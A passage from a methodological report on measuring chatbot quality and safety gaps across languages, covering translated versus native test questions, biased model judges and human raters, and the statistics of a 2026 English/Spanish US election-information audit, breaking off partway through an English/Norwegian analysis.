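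The law can also change with the audience. The Cantonese prompts used the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but the annotator judged responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Copyright in T. S. Eliot's poetry expired in Canada on 1 January 2016 but lasts in Britain until the end of 2035. A prompt meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe copyright in *The Waste Land* is therefore harmless in Canada. An auditor who applied one rule everywhere would penalise a model for a helpful and lawful answer.

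Dialect and register, meaning how formal the language is, raise a similar problem. The Farsi prompts used formal Farsi, although people may well write to chatbots in the very different informal variety. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and simplified characters, so a native speaker had to edit it heavily. The models also switched languages, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and a further 42% entirely in Mandarin. Its Cantonese safety score therefore mostly reflects the answers Cantonese speakers get in other languages, which are part of their experience, rather than the safety of answers written in Cantonese.

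Machine translation can also hide a gap between languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same test questions in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. Scores were higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and significantly higher in 12. On a reading test, average accuracy was 98.8% in English, 94.1% on the human translations and 97.7% on the machine translations, so the gap with English shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1. On a test of logical inference, it shrank from 10.0 points to 4.1.

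The comparison does not show which gap is more accurate. Language models may produce text that other models process unusually easily, which would make the smaller gap misleading. They may also have avoided mistakes like the one about the glasses. Native speakers could check by comparing both versions with the original and with the way people normally write.

### Literal, adapted and native questions

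An auditor can translate each question literally, adapt it to the local setting, or ask speakers of each language to write their own questions, and each method keeps something different constant.

| Method | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | The facts, names and details in the question | How natural, familiar or lawful the request is |
| Cultural adaptation | The purpose of the question and how familiar its setting is | The facts that the chatbot needs to know |
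| Native writing | How closely the questions resemble what people really ask | The questions themselves, including their difficulty |

Suppose an English test question is about how a tenant in Ohio can recover a deposit. A literal Japanese translation is still about Ohio, so the correct answer is the same and any gap between the chatbot's answers must come from the language or the quality of the translation. Literal translation suits an audit of Ohio's own services. An adapted version would be about Osaka, which matters more to most Japanese speakers. But if the chatbot then gave a worse answer, the auditor could not tell how much was due to the use of Japanese and how much to the chatbot's knowledge of Japanese housing law.

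Questions collected from Japanese tenants would be the most realistic, and might cover disputes that no American would think to ask about. But they would have no English counterparts, so the auditor would lose the main advantage of paired prompts. A lower score in Japanese could just mean that the Japanese questions were harder. The Hindi result in Suzgun and colleagues' news test has the same uncertainty.

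The choice between translated and locally written questions can change the results a great deal. *MultiLoKo* (2025) compared locally written questions with ones translated from English, in a test covering 31 languages. Switching between them moved GPT-4o's estimated accuracy by as much as 22 points in one direction and 14 in the other, depending on the language, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. A translated test may therefore be good enough for choosing between two chatbots, but it is a poor way to find out which language communities chatbots serve worst.

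*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites a review of more than 2,000 multilingual tests in which localised tests matched people's preferences more closely than translated ones. It adds that the review did not adjust for the models' general strength, which may explain part of the difference.

For most equity audits, the main comparison should use literal translations with a few necessary adaptations, because this keeps the prompts paired across languages. A smaller set of questions written originally in each language can then show whether the translated ones miss problems that its speakers face.

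### When a model judge scores the answers

In the joint exercise, the judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

These percentages do not show what kind of mistake the judge made. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether a response was acceptable 97% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether it counted as a refusal. In Japanese, the judge also passed many unacceptable answers. The Japanese team published the counts for one set of prompts:

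| | Answers people found unacceptable | Of those, how many the judge passed | Unacceptable rate according to people | Unacceptable rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 81 of 400 | 40 | 20.3% | 10.3% |
| Model 2 | 30 of 400 | 19 | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The judge never made the opposite mistake of failing an answer that people accepted, so its errors did not cancel out. An audit that relied on it would have reported about half the true failure rate for one model and just over a third for the other.

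The judge's most common mistake was to accept a response because it opened with a warning, even though harmful content followed. Such responses appeared in several languages, including Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. If they are more common in one language, the judge will favour that language even if it is equally likely to accept them in every language.

Refusals also take different forms across languages. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, and the judge missed any refusal that didn't come at the start. In Kiswahili, the judge counted more refusals than people did. Comparing refusal rates using only the judge could show a gap between Farsi and Kiswahili where none existed.

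Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models as judges across 25 languages. They showed each judge the same correct answers in different languages and measured how consistent its verdicts were. The average score was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The score reflects each judge's consistency with itself across languages, not its agreement with people.

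A kappa of 0.3 can overstate how inconsistent a judge is. When nearly all its verdicts are the same, chance alone produces high agreement, so kappa can be low even if the verdict rarely changes between languages. GPT-3.5 scored only 0.14 on one set of reading questions, but it marked 97.7% of the answers as correct, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. The same calculation for Llama-3.3 on maths problems gives only 59%, which would be too low to be useful in an audit. The auditor should therefore report how often the judge's verdicts are correct in each language, as well as a kappa.

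Judges can also score the same content higher in some languages than in others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic judges the same professionally translated material in 23 languages. Four were general language models scoring from 1 to 5, and they gave Hindi and Hebrew about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than Italian, French and Spanish. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score the quality of an answer. With a single pass mark for all languages, the reward models' pass rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages.

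In a common test of judges, a judge chooses the better of two answers in the same language. The evaluators usually chose correctly more than 90% of the time, but this test would miss the problem because a judge can always rank the better Hindi answer first and still score both answers too generously.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that most judges preferred the English answer when the two answers were in different languages. They also cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower marks to answers in languages with little digital text, the opposite of the result for Hindi and Hebrew. The direction of language bias seems to depend on the judge and the task, so an auditor has to test the judge in use rather than apply a standard correction.

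Researchers often skip that test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in languages with little digital text. In 23 of them, the researchers had compared the judge with people or with known correct labels in at least one language. Sometimes that was only English. For example, one judge scored conversations in five languages, but people had checked it only in English. Eight papers had no direct check, and three of those scored languages with little digital text. In 15 papers, every judge came from a single family of models.

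### How a judge can erase a real gap

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 health questions in English and the same 1,000 in Japanese. It gives 100 seriously wrong answers in English and 180 in Japanese. The judge never marks a good answer as wrong, but it catches 90% of the wrong ones in English and only half in Japanese, which is close to its performance on Model 1 in the joint exercise. The other numbers are invented.

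| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really wrong | 100 (10%) | 180 (18%) |
| Share of wrong answers the judge catches | 90% | 50% |
| Answers the judge marks as wrong | 90 (9%) | 90 (9%) |

The measured gap is zero, although the real gap is 8 percentage points. Asking more questions would make the auditor more certain of the wrong conclusion, because the confidence interval would narrow around zero.

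The opposite error, marking good answers as wrong, can create a false gap. If the chatbot gave 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 in each language, and the judge caught 90 of them in each, the two languages would score the same. But if the judge also failed 5% of the 900 good Japanese answers, it would mark 90 + 45 = 135 answers as wrong in Japanese and only 90 in English, and the audit would report a 4.5-point disadvantage for Japanese.

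An auditor who knows the catch rates can correct the first result by dividing the judge's count by the catch rate, which gives 90 / 0.9 = 100 and, for Japanese, 90 / 0.5 = 180. But the catch rate is an estimate. If people had confirmed only 40 wrong Japanese answers and the judge had caught 20 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%. The corrected Japanese failure rate would then be between about 14% and 26%. The auditor could still say that Japanese speakers were worse off, but not by how much.

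### Human raters who read different languages

Replacing the judge with people does not remove the problem, because the people who score Arabic are usually not the people who score English. In *Cross-lingual effects of AI-generated content on human work* (Koo, 2025), for example, GPT-4 answered 200 common business problems in English, Arabic and Chinese. Two native speakers of each language rated the answers in that language for completeness, relevance, actionability (how clearly an answer tells the reader what to do) and creativity.

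The Arabic answers scored lower than the English ones on all four measures, by between 0.36 and 1.67 standard deviations, and the Chinese answers scored lower by between 1.20 and 1.74. These differences are very large, but nobody rated answers in more than one language, so the two Chinese raters could have produced the same results by being stricter. The raters had two weeks of training to align their standards, but Koo acknowledges that their backgrounds may still have affected how they marked. High agreement between the two raters within a language would not rule out a difference in strictness between languages, because both raters could be equally strict.

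The second part of the study handles differences in rater strictness better. Koo asked 480 people, 160 per language, to write an email about a business problem, and half of them saw an answer from GPT-4 first. Koo then compared emails written with and without this help in the same language, and tested whether the improvement was larger in English (an interaction between AI help and language). If the Arabic raters mark every email half a point too low, the error affects both groups of Arabic emails equally and cancels out.

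GPT-4's help improved completeness and relevance by similar amounts in all three languages. Compared with English, the gain in actionability was 0.59 standard deviations smaller in Arabic (p = 0.015) and 0.47 smaller in Chinese (p = 0.022), and the gain in creativity was 0.49 smaller in Chinese (p = 0.016). However, Koo made eight such comparisons, across four measures and two languages, and none of these three differences would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that Arabic and Chinese speakers gained less is therefore suggestive, and much weaker than the very large differences in the first part imply.

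The results of the two parts are also hard to reconcile. Chinese raters found GPT-4's answers 1.74 standard deviations less relevant than English raters did, yet the answers helped Chinese writers produce relevant emails about as much as they helped English writers. The writers may have ignored the irrelevant parts, or the Chinese raters in the first part may have been stricter. Nobody rated both languages, so the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

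Raters in the joint exercise also applied different standards, even with shared guidelines. The English and French annotators received nearly the same answer about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought it was detailed enough to use. The Cantonese annotator, following the guidelines strictly, accepted a response that gave a warning and then harmful details. Annotators in other languages commonly marked such responses as unacceptable. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier decisions.

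Another 19 mismatches between Korean and English resulted from differences in the annotators' judgement. In all 19, annotators scored the jailbreaking attempt as successful in Korean and unsuccessful in English. Including them would have raised the number of mismatches in that direction from 98 to 117, compared with 29 in the opposite direction.

### Making the scores comparable

*Bilingual raters* can score answers in both languages, which removes any difference between separate groups of raters. If the auditor mixes the languages in random order, a rater who becomes stricter over time affects both equally. Bilingual raters may still be more demanding in their stronger language, and they are hard to find for some pairs, such as Telugu and Japanese. Even if they score only 100 answers in each language, the auditor can compare their marks with those of the regular raters.

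*Shared anchor answers* measure raters' strictness directly. The auditor prepares a set of good, middling and bad answers, translates them carefully into every language and mixes them in with the chatbot's answers. Suppose English raters give the anchors an average of 3.8 out of 5 and Arabic raters give them 3.4. If the chatbot's Arabic answers then score 0.6 below its English ones, about 0.4 of that gap probably comes from the raters. The method relies on the anchors being equally good in each language, so a clumsy translation would make fair raters look strict.

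*Blind back-translation* helps to check the prompts. Someone who has not seen the original translates the foreign version back into English, and the auditor compares the result with the original. This would probably have caught both the German glasses and the Malay "copy". It can also give false reassurance. A stiff, word-for-word translation often translates back into almost exactly the original English, even though no native speaker would write it, and a skilled back-translator may repair a mistake without noticing. Back-translation would also not reveal that a copyright had expired in Canada or that the Farsi was too formal.

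Translating a chatbot's answers into English lets one group of raters score them all without knowing the original language, but it also hides faults that matter to users. In the joint exercise, some Telugu answers were so incoherent that the annotators could only estimate a translation. A fluent English version would make such answers look better than they were.

*Judge validation in every language* means having people score a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdict. In the joint exercise, as in Jin and colleagues' study, annotators could see the verdict, so the disagreement rates may be too low. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each, so nobody could measure how much two annotators would disagree. For each language, the auditor should report separately what share of bad answers the judge catches and what share of good ones it rejects. When bad answers are rare, a random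 sample will contain too few of them to estimate the share caught.

Planted errors can make up for that shortage. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes good answers in many languages, damages them in known ways and checks whether the judge prefers the originals. This needs no human labels, so it would work even for languages with few raters. But because the judge is choosing between two answers, the test can miss a judge that scores one language too generously. An auditor could check for this by giving the judge the damaged answers one at a time and counting how many it passes in each language. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a chatbot's own mistakes, so a judge that misses many of them is unsafe to use, and even one that catches them all still needs a human check.

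## US election questions in English and Spanish: measuring a gap and its uncertainty

The measured gap between languages is only an estimate, even when an auditor scores every language fairly. In September 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation, published an audit of election information in English and Spanish. The audit found a large gap between the two languages on ordinary questions about voting, but almost none when users repeated false claims.

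The audit, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), covers six models in ten states. For each state the team wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot, and 5 adversarial questions that presupposed a false or misleading claim. Seven of the ordinary questions were standard across the states. Every model received every question once in each language, with web search on. That makes 10 × 20 × 6 × 2 = 2,400 responses, or 900 ordinary and 300 adversarial per language.

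The researchers first used official sources to compile a full answer to each ordinary question. Analysts then sorted the responses into four main groups: accurate and complete, incomplete or hedging, outdated, and inaccurate. An incomplete response got the main point right, but a voter who relied on it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

### A fall of 16 percentage points

In English, 71% of the responses to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, though by very different amounts.

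| Model | English | Spanish | Points lost in Spanish (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 (−1 to 15) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | about 63% | over 20 (about 11 to 31) |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 (−1 to 21) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 (3 to 25) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 (12 to 34) |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% | 23 (12 to 34) |
| All six | 71% | 55% | 16 (12 to 20) |

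The Spanish figures for Grok and Sonnet are calculated from their published gaps, and Gemini's from the overall average. The intervals are a first approximation, calculated as if each language were a separate sample.

Incomplete or hedging responses accounted for about 10 of the 16 points of decline. The other 6 points came from outdated and inaccurate responses, which rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Spanish speakers therefore mostly lost details, such as a registration deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot (one that officials set aside until they confirm the voter is eligible). The Spanish responses were about as long as the English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

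Failure to search the web may explain some of them. Only a third of the responses that cited no source were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. A model that answers without searching is likely to miss recent changes in state law.

De la Fuente and colleagues describe the overall decline as "16 percent" in their key findings, but it is 16 percentage points. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages, while a percentage change is relative to the starting value. A 16% fall from 71% would have left 60% of the Spanish responses accurate and complete. The share actually fell to 55%, a relative decline of 23%. The same mistake has a larger effect on the errors. They describe errors as "6 percent more likely" in Spanish, but a rise from 12% to 18% makes them 50% more likely.

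The report also mentions a "14-point gap" in one place. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because two figures that round to 71 and 55 must be at least 15 points apart. The models' separate gaps average about 16 points, which supports a gap of 16 rather than 14.

### False claims: little difference in refutation

The adversarial questions included one about why Arizona uses ballot drop boxes "if there has been evidence" of people depositing several ballots at once. The models refuted the claims in these questions 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. They endorsed them in 4 of 300 English responses and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Chance alone would often produce a difference of that size. Muse Spark did better in Spanish, refuting 82% of the claims compared with 76% in English, but with 50 questions per language, that is a difference of three responses.

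The gap was therefore 16 points on ordinary questions and 2 points on adversarial ones. In factorial design terms, language interacts with question type. Pooling all the responses would give success rates of 76% in English and 63.5% in Spanish, a gap of 12.5 points that differs from the gap for either type. The pooled gap would also depend on the mix of questions. With 5 ordinary and 15 adversarial questions per state, the same models would have shown a pooled gap of 5.5 points.

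However, the audit judged the two types of question by different standards. A response to an ordinary question had to be complete, while a response to a false claim only had to reject it clearly. If the audit had also accepted incomplete responses to ordinary questions, as long as they were neither outdated nor inaccurate, the success rates for those questions would have been about 88% in English and 82% in Spanish. That 6-point gap is only 4 points larger than the gap for false claims, and the 95% interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 10 points. Much of the contrast may therefore come from how strictly the audit scored each type of question.

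Stricter scoring of the adversarial responses widens the gap. The models directed users to an official source in 81% of English responses and 69% of Spanish ones, a gap of 12 points. A Spanish speaker who repeats a rumour about drop boxes is corrected about as often as an English speaker, but is less often given a way to check the correction. Even a link may not help much, since *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) found in a separate test that only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were pages in Spanish.

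An auditor should report results for the two types of question separately and state what counted as success for each. A pooled figure is useful only to someone who knows how often real voters ask each type.

### From 900 separate responses to 900 pairs

The simplest calculation treats the 900 English and 900 Spanish responses as unrelated samples. The standard error of the gap is then √(0.71 × 0.29/900 + 0.55 × 0.45/900) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 16 ± 4.4 points, or roughly 12 to 20.

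The responses are not unrelated, though, because these are paired prompts, and a question that is hard in English is often hard in Spanish too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for one model in two languages:

variance of the difference = variance in English + variance in Spanish − 2 × covariance

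The covariance measures how much success in one language and success in the other vary together. If it is positive, which is likely here, the interval narrows.

The audit's published percentages don't show how the pairs split, so suppose they split like this:

| | Spanish complete | Spanish not complete |
|---|---|---|
| **English complete** | 432 | 207 |
| **English not complete** | 63 | 198 |

The totals match the audit, with 639 complete responses in English (71%) and 495 in Spanish (55%). Only the English response is complete in 207 pairs and only the Spanish one in 63, so 270 of the 900 pairs (30%) are mismatched. The standard error of the 16-point gap is √((0.30 − 0.16²)/900) = 0.017, and the interval narrows to about 13 to 19 points.

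Pairing could matter more for a single model. GPT-5.5 gave 134 complete responses out of 150 in English and 123 in Spanish. If 15 pairs were complete only in English and 4 only in Spanish, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If the counts were 24 and 13, that probability would be about 10%. Both splits give the same 7-point gap, so an auditor should publish the number of mismatched pairs as well as the two percentages.

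### Six models, but only 150 questions

Six models answered each question, so the 900 pairs come from only 150 questions. As with NewsGuard's ten false claims, responses to the same question may share an error, so they provide less information than independent responses. Statisticians call a group of related responses a cluster.

The audit shows clear signs that responses to the same question tended to be wrong together. On four of the questions, 7 to 9 of the 12 responses were outdated or inaccurate, compared with an average of about two per question. If errors were independent, only about one audit in ten would have even one question with seven or more. On a question about mistakes on Pennsylvania mail ballots, every model gave an outdated answer in at least one language because it missed a 2025 court ruling that a wrong or missing date alone cannot disqualify a ballot.

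Errors that all six models make in both languages cancel out when the languages are compared. But if all six overlook a court ruling only in Spanish, they all do worse in Spanish on that question, and the overall gap depends heavily on whether the auditor happened to ask it.

Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error. For each pair, the auditor subtracts the average gap from that pair's difference. The auditor then adds up the six results for each question, squares each total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by 900. Six deviations of +1 on one question add up to 6, which squares to 36. The ordinary formula squares them separately, which gives a total of only 6. Positive and negative deviations on the same question largely cancel out.

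The adjustment can be large. Miller computed it for MGSM, a set of 250 maths questions that each appear in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each question as one cluster raised the standard error of a model's average score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

For the election audit, the size of the adjustment depends on how strongly the six models' language differences agree. With a correlation of r between them, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 5r. Starting from the invented pairs above, the 16-point gap has these intervals:

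| Assumption | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Responses unrelated | 12 to 20 |
| Paired, models' differences unrelated (r = 0) | 13 to 19 |
| Paired, r = 0.2 | 11 to 21 |
| Paired, r = 0.5 | 10 to 22 |
| Paired, r = 1 | 8 to 24 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that all six models showed exactly the same language difference on every question. The models' published gaps differ, so the correlation must be below 1, but the interval would exclude zero even at 1. Clustering by question could therefore make the estimate of the gap much less precise without casting doubt on whether the gap exists.

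The seven standard questions create larger clusters, since each appears in ten states. "Can I vote by mail?" had one of the widest gaps: 42% of Spanish responses were complete, compared with 77% of English responses. An auditor can treat all ten state versions of a question as one cluster of 60 pairs. If the language differences within each cluster had a correlation of just 0.1, the interval would run from about 9 to 23 points.

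### How to resample whole questions

An auditor can use the bootstrap to estimate uncertainty without assuming a correlation. The bootstrap imitates repeating the audit by drawing new samples from the results. The auditor draws questions rather than single responses and keeps each question's responses together, so the samples reflect the correlation in the data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for paraphrases of a question, which are also not independent of one another.

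A small invented example has five questions, each answered by six models in both languages.

| Question | Complete in English | Complete in Spanish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Spanish has 5 fewer complete responses than English out of 30, a gap of 17 points. To estimate the uncertainty, the auditor draws five questions at random, putting each back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. If the draw is B, B, D, E, A, Spanish has 9 fewer complete responses and the gap is 30 points. If it is A, C, C, D, E, the gap is 3 points. The gap depends mostly on how often B is drawn. Drawing the 30 pairs separately would split up question B's pairs and make the result look more stable than it is.

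For the full audit, the procedure would be:

1. Put the 12 responses to each of the 150 ordinary questions together, six in English and six in Spanish.
2. Within each state, draw 15 questions at random with replacement, and take all 12 responses each time a question comes up.
3. Calculate the gap between English and Spanish across the whole draw.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the gaps. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

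Drawing within states keeps the ten states fixed, which is right because the researchers chose them deliberately. To find the interval for one model, the auditor repeats these steps using only that model's responses. To allow for the seven standard questions, the auditor draws each one together with all its state versions. The audit's datasets are available to researchers on request, so others could run this calculation. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can compute paired and clustered intervals from a table of scores.

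The resulting interval covers similar questions put to these six models. It says nothing about a seventh model, however many times the auditor resamples.

### What one answer per question can support

The team asked each question once per model and language, although a model can give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between a model's answers to one question from the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Scores from a single run contain both kinds of variation, although one run is not enough to separate them. An interval based on one answer to each of many questions therefore already allows for the randomness of the answers, so asking each question only once does not undermine the overall 16-point gap.

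A single pair of answers is weak evidence of a gap between languages. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question completely in either language, one answer will be complete and the other incomplete in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of English-Spanish pairs. De la Fuente and colleagues report that Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer about voting by mail only for Arizona. They had one answer per state, so another run could have produced a complete answer for Utah instead, or for three states. The audit can show that Muse Spark did badly on this question across the ten states, but not that Arizona is an exception.

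Asking each question several times would reduce the uncertainty. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very hard to very easy, averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of a score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the variation from the choice of questions remains. Wang finds that in paired comparisons between models, the randomness of the answers usually adds more variation than the choice of questions, so repeats may help even more there. The auditor has to average the answers to each question rather than count them as new questions.

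In the same example, asking every election question twice would narrow the interval by about 18%, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it by 29%. But repeats don't require researching new reference answers, so they could be the better use of a small budget for an auditor who has to check election law in ten states.

Other kinds of variation would remain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effects of prompt wording and the choice of model judge do not shrink as the number of questions grows. Chatbots also change over time. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found factual errors in 6.9% of Google AI's responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025. It found none from either in early 2026, although that second round covered fewer states. During the second round, Google began replacing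 its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Asking a question ten times in one week would not have revealed either change.

### How the design could bias the gap

Collecting more responses would not correct a bias that affects one language more than the other. The Spanish prompts are one possible source of such a bias. In the audit's published lists, 7 of the 150 ordinary questions are missing a part in Spanish. For example, the English question about registering in Minnesota also asks for the deadline, but the Spanish version does not. Two more Spanish questions leave out the name of the state, although the team set each query's location to the relevant state.

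If analysts marked Spanish responses as incomplete for not answering something the prompt never asked, they created part of the gap. The nine questions with faulty Spanish prompts account for 54 of the 900 Spanish responses, so these faults can explain at most 6 points of the 16-point gap, and probably far fewer. They could matter more for particular topics, such as voting by mail, where two of the ten Spanish prompts omit the English version's follow-up about whether voters must keep requesting a ballot.

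The team used developer interfaces for five of the six models. These let software send questions to a model without all the instructions and safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps. If the missing features work better in one language, leaving them out changes the measured gap. For example, after an earlier test, Anthropic said it had adjusted its systems so that Spanish questions would more reliably trigger a pop-up linking to official voting information. A test through a developer interface might never show that pop-up, and would then miss any difference in how well it worked in each language.

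Analysts typed Muse Spark's questions into Meta's consumer chatbot by hand, which provides a partial check on the results from developer interfaces. Muse Spark's 23-point gap between English and Spanish was among the largest, so the disparity is not confined to those interfaces. The different collection method makes it less reliable to compare Muse Spark's overall accuracy with that of the other models, but it doesn't affect the comparison between Muse Spark's own English and Spanish responses.

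English and Spanish speakers may also differ in how often they get an answer. Gardner tested seven AI products, including Google's search summaries, and found that 32% of the Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error or no answer, against 14% of the same questions in English. The Spanish part used only four questions in three states, and the figure combines deliberate refusals with technical failures. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, the four scoring categories account for about 99% of the English responses, so refusals in English were rare. People who use a consumer product in Spanish could get both fewer answers and less complete ones.

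The choice of states affects the accuracy rates more clearly than the gap between languages. The researchers picked the ten states partly for recent changes in election rules, lawsuits and past controversies, which make outdated answers more likely. The results give little sign that the gap would be smaller in states with simpler rules, where a Spanish answer has fewer exceptions to omit, but ten states are too few to be sure. Minnesota had the widest gap, with 77% accuracy in English and 50% in Spanish. Pennsylvania had the highest English score, 82%, but only 57% in Spanish. The sample also excludes California and Florida, which have very large Spanish-speaking populations, so the average does not represent Spanish-speaking voters nationally.

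Scoring is a harder problem because the coders could see which language they were reading. A language model first checked each ordinary response against the reference answer for possible omissions and errors, and one of seven analysts then assigned the code. Analysts who expected worse answers in Spanish may have looked harder for omissions in those answers, and the model may have flagged more omissions in one language, as judges did in the government institutes' test. Analysts independently reviewed 300 responses, but the report does not say how often they agreed with the original codes.

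A language model coded the responses to the adversarial questions. The researchers told it that half the responses were in Spanish and instructed it to look for gaps between the languages and not to grade Spanish leniently. Any resulting bias would probably make Spanish look worse, so the finding of a small gap is a little more convincing. But people checked only 5% of these codes, about 30 responses, and put the model's accuracy at between 92% and 100%. An 8% error rate would be four times the 2-point gap.

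The last check on the ordinary questions compared English and Spanish responses side by side. The analysts selected the 25 questions with the largest differences between the languages, 300 responses in all, and asked whether the differences were real. This can catch false differences but not real ones that the coders missed. Suppose that in 100 pairs the coders wrongly failed 10 Spanish responses whose English partners passed, and wrongly passed 10 others whose English partners also passed. The errors cancel out, so the measured gap is correct. Reviewing only mismatched pairs would correct the first 10 errors but not the others, and so understate the gap by 10 percentage points. Also reviewing a random sample that includes pairs with matching codes would avoid this.

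Of the known faults, shortened Spanish prompts and suspicious coders would exaggerate the gap, while reviewing only the mismatches would shrink it. A disparity in completeness is still the most likely explanation for a 16-point difference that appears in all six models, but the disparity's true size is less certain than any of the intervals above suggest.

### A smaller test in 2024

An earlier test had found more errors in Spanish than in English. *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* (Dugdale, Palta and Olavarría, 2024) describes a joint investigation by several groups, including the news site Proof News and the fact-checkers at Factchequeado. The team asked five models 25 questions that an Arizona voter might have, in both English and Spanish, which gave 250 responses. Two fact-checkers rated each response, and a third broke ties. They found inaccurate information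 in 52% of the Spanish responses and 43% of the English ones. The article's summary box gives 50% and 40% instead.

Some of the Spanish answers were about the wrong country. When asked what a "federal only voter" is, Llama 3 explained in Spanish how people vote in Mexico. The term refers to Arizona voters who have not provided documents proving their citizenship and can vote only in federal elections. Real users may not name a state, but nearly all the prompts in the 2026 audit do, so the audit would rarely detect this kind of mistake.

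The main figures correspond to 65 inaccurate responses out of 125 in Spanish and 54 out of 125 in English, a gap of 8.8 percentage points. Treating the responses as unrelated gives a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/125 + 0.43 × 0.57/125) = 0.063, a 95% interval from about −3 to 21 points, and a p-value of 0.16. If each model's English and Spanish results had a correlation of 0.4, as in the invented pairs earlier, the interval would narrow to between −1 and 18 points. If the five models' language differences also had a correlation of 0.2 with one another, it would widen to between −4 and 22 points.

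The closest measure in the 2026 audit is the share of outdated or inaccurate responses, which was 6 percentage points higher in Spanish. That gap falls well inside the 2024 interval, so the two results are compatible, although the 2024 test also counted broken links as errors. On its own, the 2024 result was consistent with either a serious disparity or none.

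## Separating the language of the question from the language of the answer

In the election audit, Spanish questions received Spanish answers, so the results can't show whether the models understood Spanish questions less well, wrote less complete answers in Spanish, or both. A developer trying to close the 16-point gap would need to know which.

"Using a chatbot in Norwegian" can involve up to three languages, because the instruction, any source material and the answer can each be in a different one. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who writes instructions in Spanish, pastes in a thread of English emails and asks for a summary in Chinese. To find out which of these languages causes a problem, the auditor varies each one independently and tests the combinations.

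### Four combinations of English and Norwegian

The simplest design uses two languages for the questions and the same two for the answers. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, Nguyen, Tieu and colleagues (2026) put 68 questions about ethics, culture, health and social life to five models, most of them now dated: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Phi-4. Each model answered the English and Norwegian versions of every question once in each language. The researchers dropped a question for a model if any of its four answers was missing, which left 337 answers for each combination of question and answer language. They then compared the average number of words.

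| | English answer | Norwegian answer | Change with a Norwegian answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question | 427.8 | 203.8 | −224.0 |
| Norwegian question | 268.2 | 344.6 | +76.4 |
| Change with a Norwegian question | −159.6 | +140.8 | |

An ordinary audit would compare only the all-English and all-Norwegian cells, and would find that Norwegian speakers get answers 83 words (19%) shorter. It would miss the other two cells, where the question and answer were in different languages and the answers were shortest.

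### Why a "main effect" may be a simple effect

Nguyen and colleagues analysed the lengths with a regression, which fits one equation to all the answers. Leaving out its adjustments for the model and the question, the equation is roughly:

words = 427.8 − 159.7 × Q − 224.3 × A + 300.7 × Q × A

Q is 1 for a Norwegian question and 0 for an English one, and A is coded the same way for the answer, so English is the baseline. The paper confirms this in a second version of the analysis, which labels the two language coefficients as changes from the all-English condition. The coefficients differ slightly from those in the table because the regression includes six more answers.

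The equation reproduces the four cells:

- English question, English answer: 427.8
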